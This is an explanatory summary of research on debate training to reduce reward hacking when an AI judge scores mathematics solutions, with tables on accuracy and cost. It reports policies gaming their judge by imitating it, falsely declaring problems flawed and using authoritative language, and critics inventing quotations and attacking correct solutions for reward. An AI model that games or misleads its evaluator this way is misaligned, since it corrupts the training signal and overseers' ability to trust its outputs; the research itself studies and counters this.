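Debate training keeps the evaluator's weights fixed and gives it arguments against each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a frozen, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers, but neither the judge nor the training reward used those answers.

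In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The researchers sampled the judge eight times and used the share of favorable verdicts as the reward. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If six of eight verdicts favored the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training on both roles updated the same weights. As an upper reference point, the researchers trained a policy that was rewarded for matching the correct answer.

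| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Debate | 74.7% | accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% | accuracy leveled off |

At its peak, debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. They consider debate's stable accuracy more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell which version of the baseline policy to keep.

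In the baseline, the policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60% almost all did. The policy also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debate version, the solver did not learn to imitate the judge or a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge continued to check solutions step by step, and its verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

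Other changes to the baseline did not help. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy exploited it faster. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Debate with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than the baseline.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a single critique gave less protection, but adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

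### How critics exploit the judge

Debate adds a critic that gives the judge new information but also has an incentive to mislead it. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers then penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits worked. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. But a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

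Even with the limits, the critic learned to attack correct solutions. It had instructions to confirm them and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this to a degree, since developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts.

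In a separate experiment with correct labels, the critic learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

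Kenton and colleagues also describe less favorable results from Wells and colleagues (2026), who used debate to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this happened because the problems were too easy. The policy could already solve most of them, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The two studies differed in several other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

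*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped reliably only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help.

### Cost and scale

The costs of these methods differ greatly, and researchers have tested several of them only on policies that are small by current standards.

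| Method | Main extra cost | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | a second gradient calculation for each update | 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining (Coste and colleagues) | fine-tuning and running five reward models | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) | pretraining five models from scratch | T5-large (770 million parameters) and PaLM 2 XXS |
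| REFORM | two further language models, a search and a new reward model | 7 billion parameters |
| Debate | more training steps and text to generate | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |

Gradient regularization adds little to training time because generating answers takes far longer than updating the policy. In one set of runs, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the method lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Collecting new human comparisons can take much more effort because the work grows with every round of training.

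The pessimistic reward model has results only for Reddit summaries and film reviews. Debate has the strongest evidence from a large policy, but it slowed training. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Giving the solver and critic separate weights would avoid interference between them but double the memory needed.

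Their experiment also covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. Developers most need learned judges for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be much harder for a judge to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one in those tasks.
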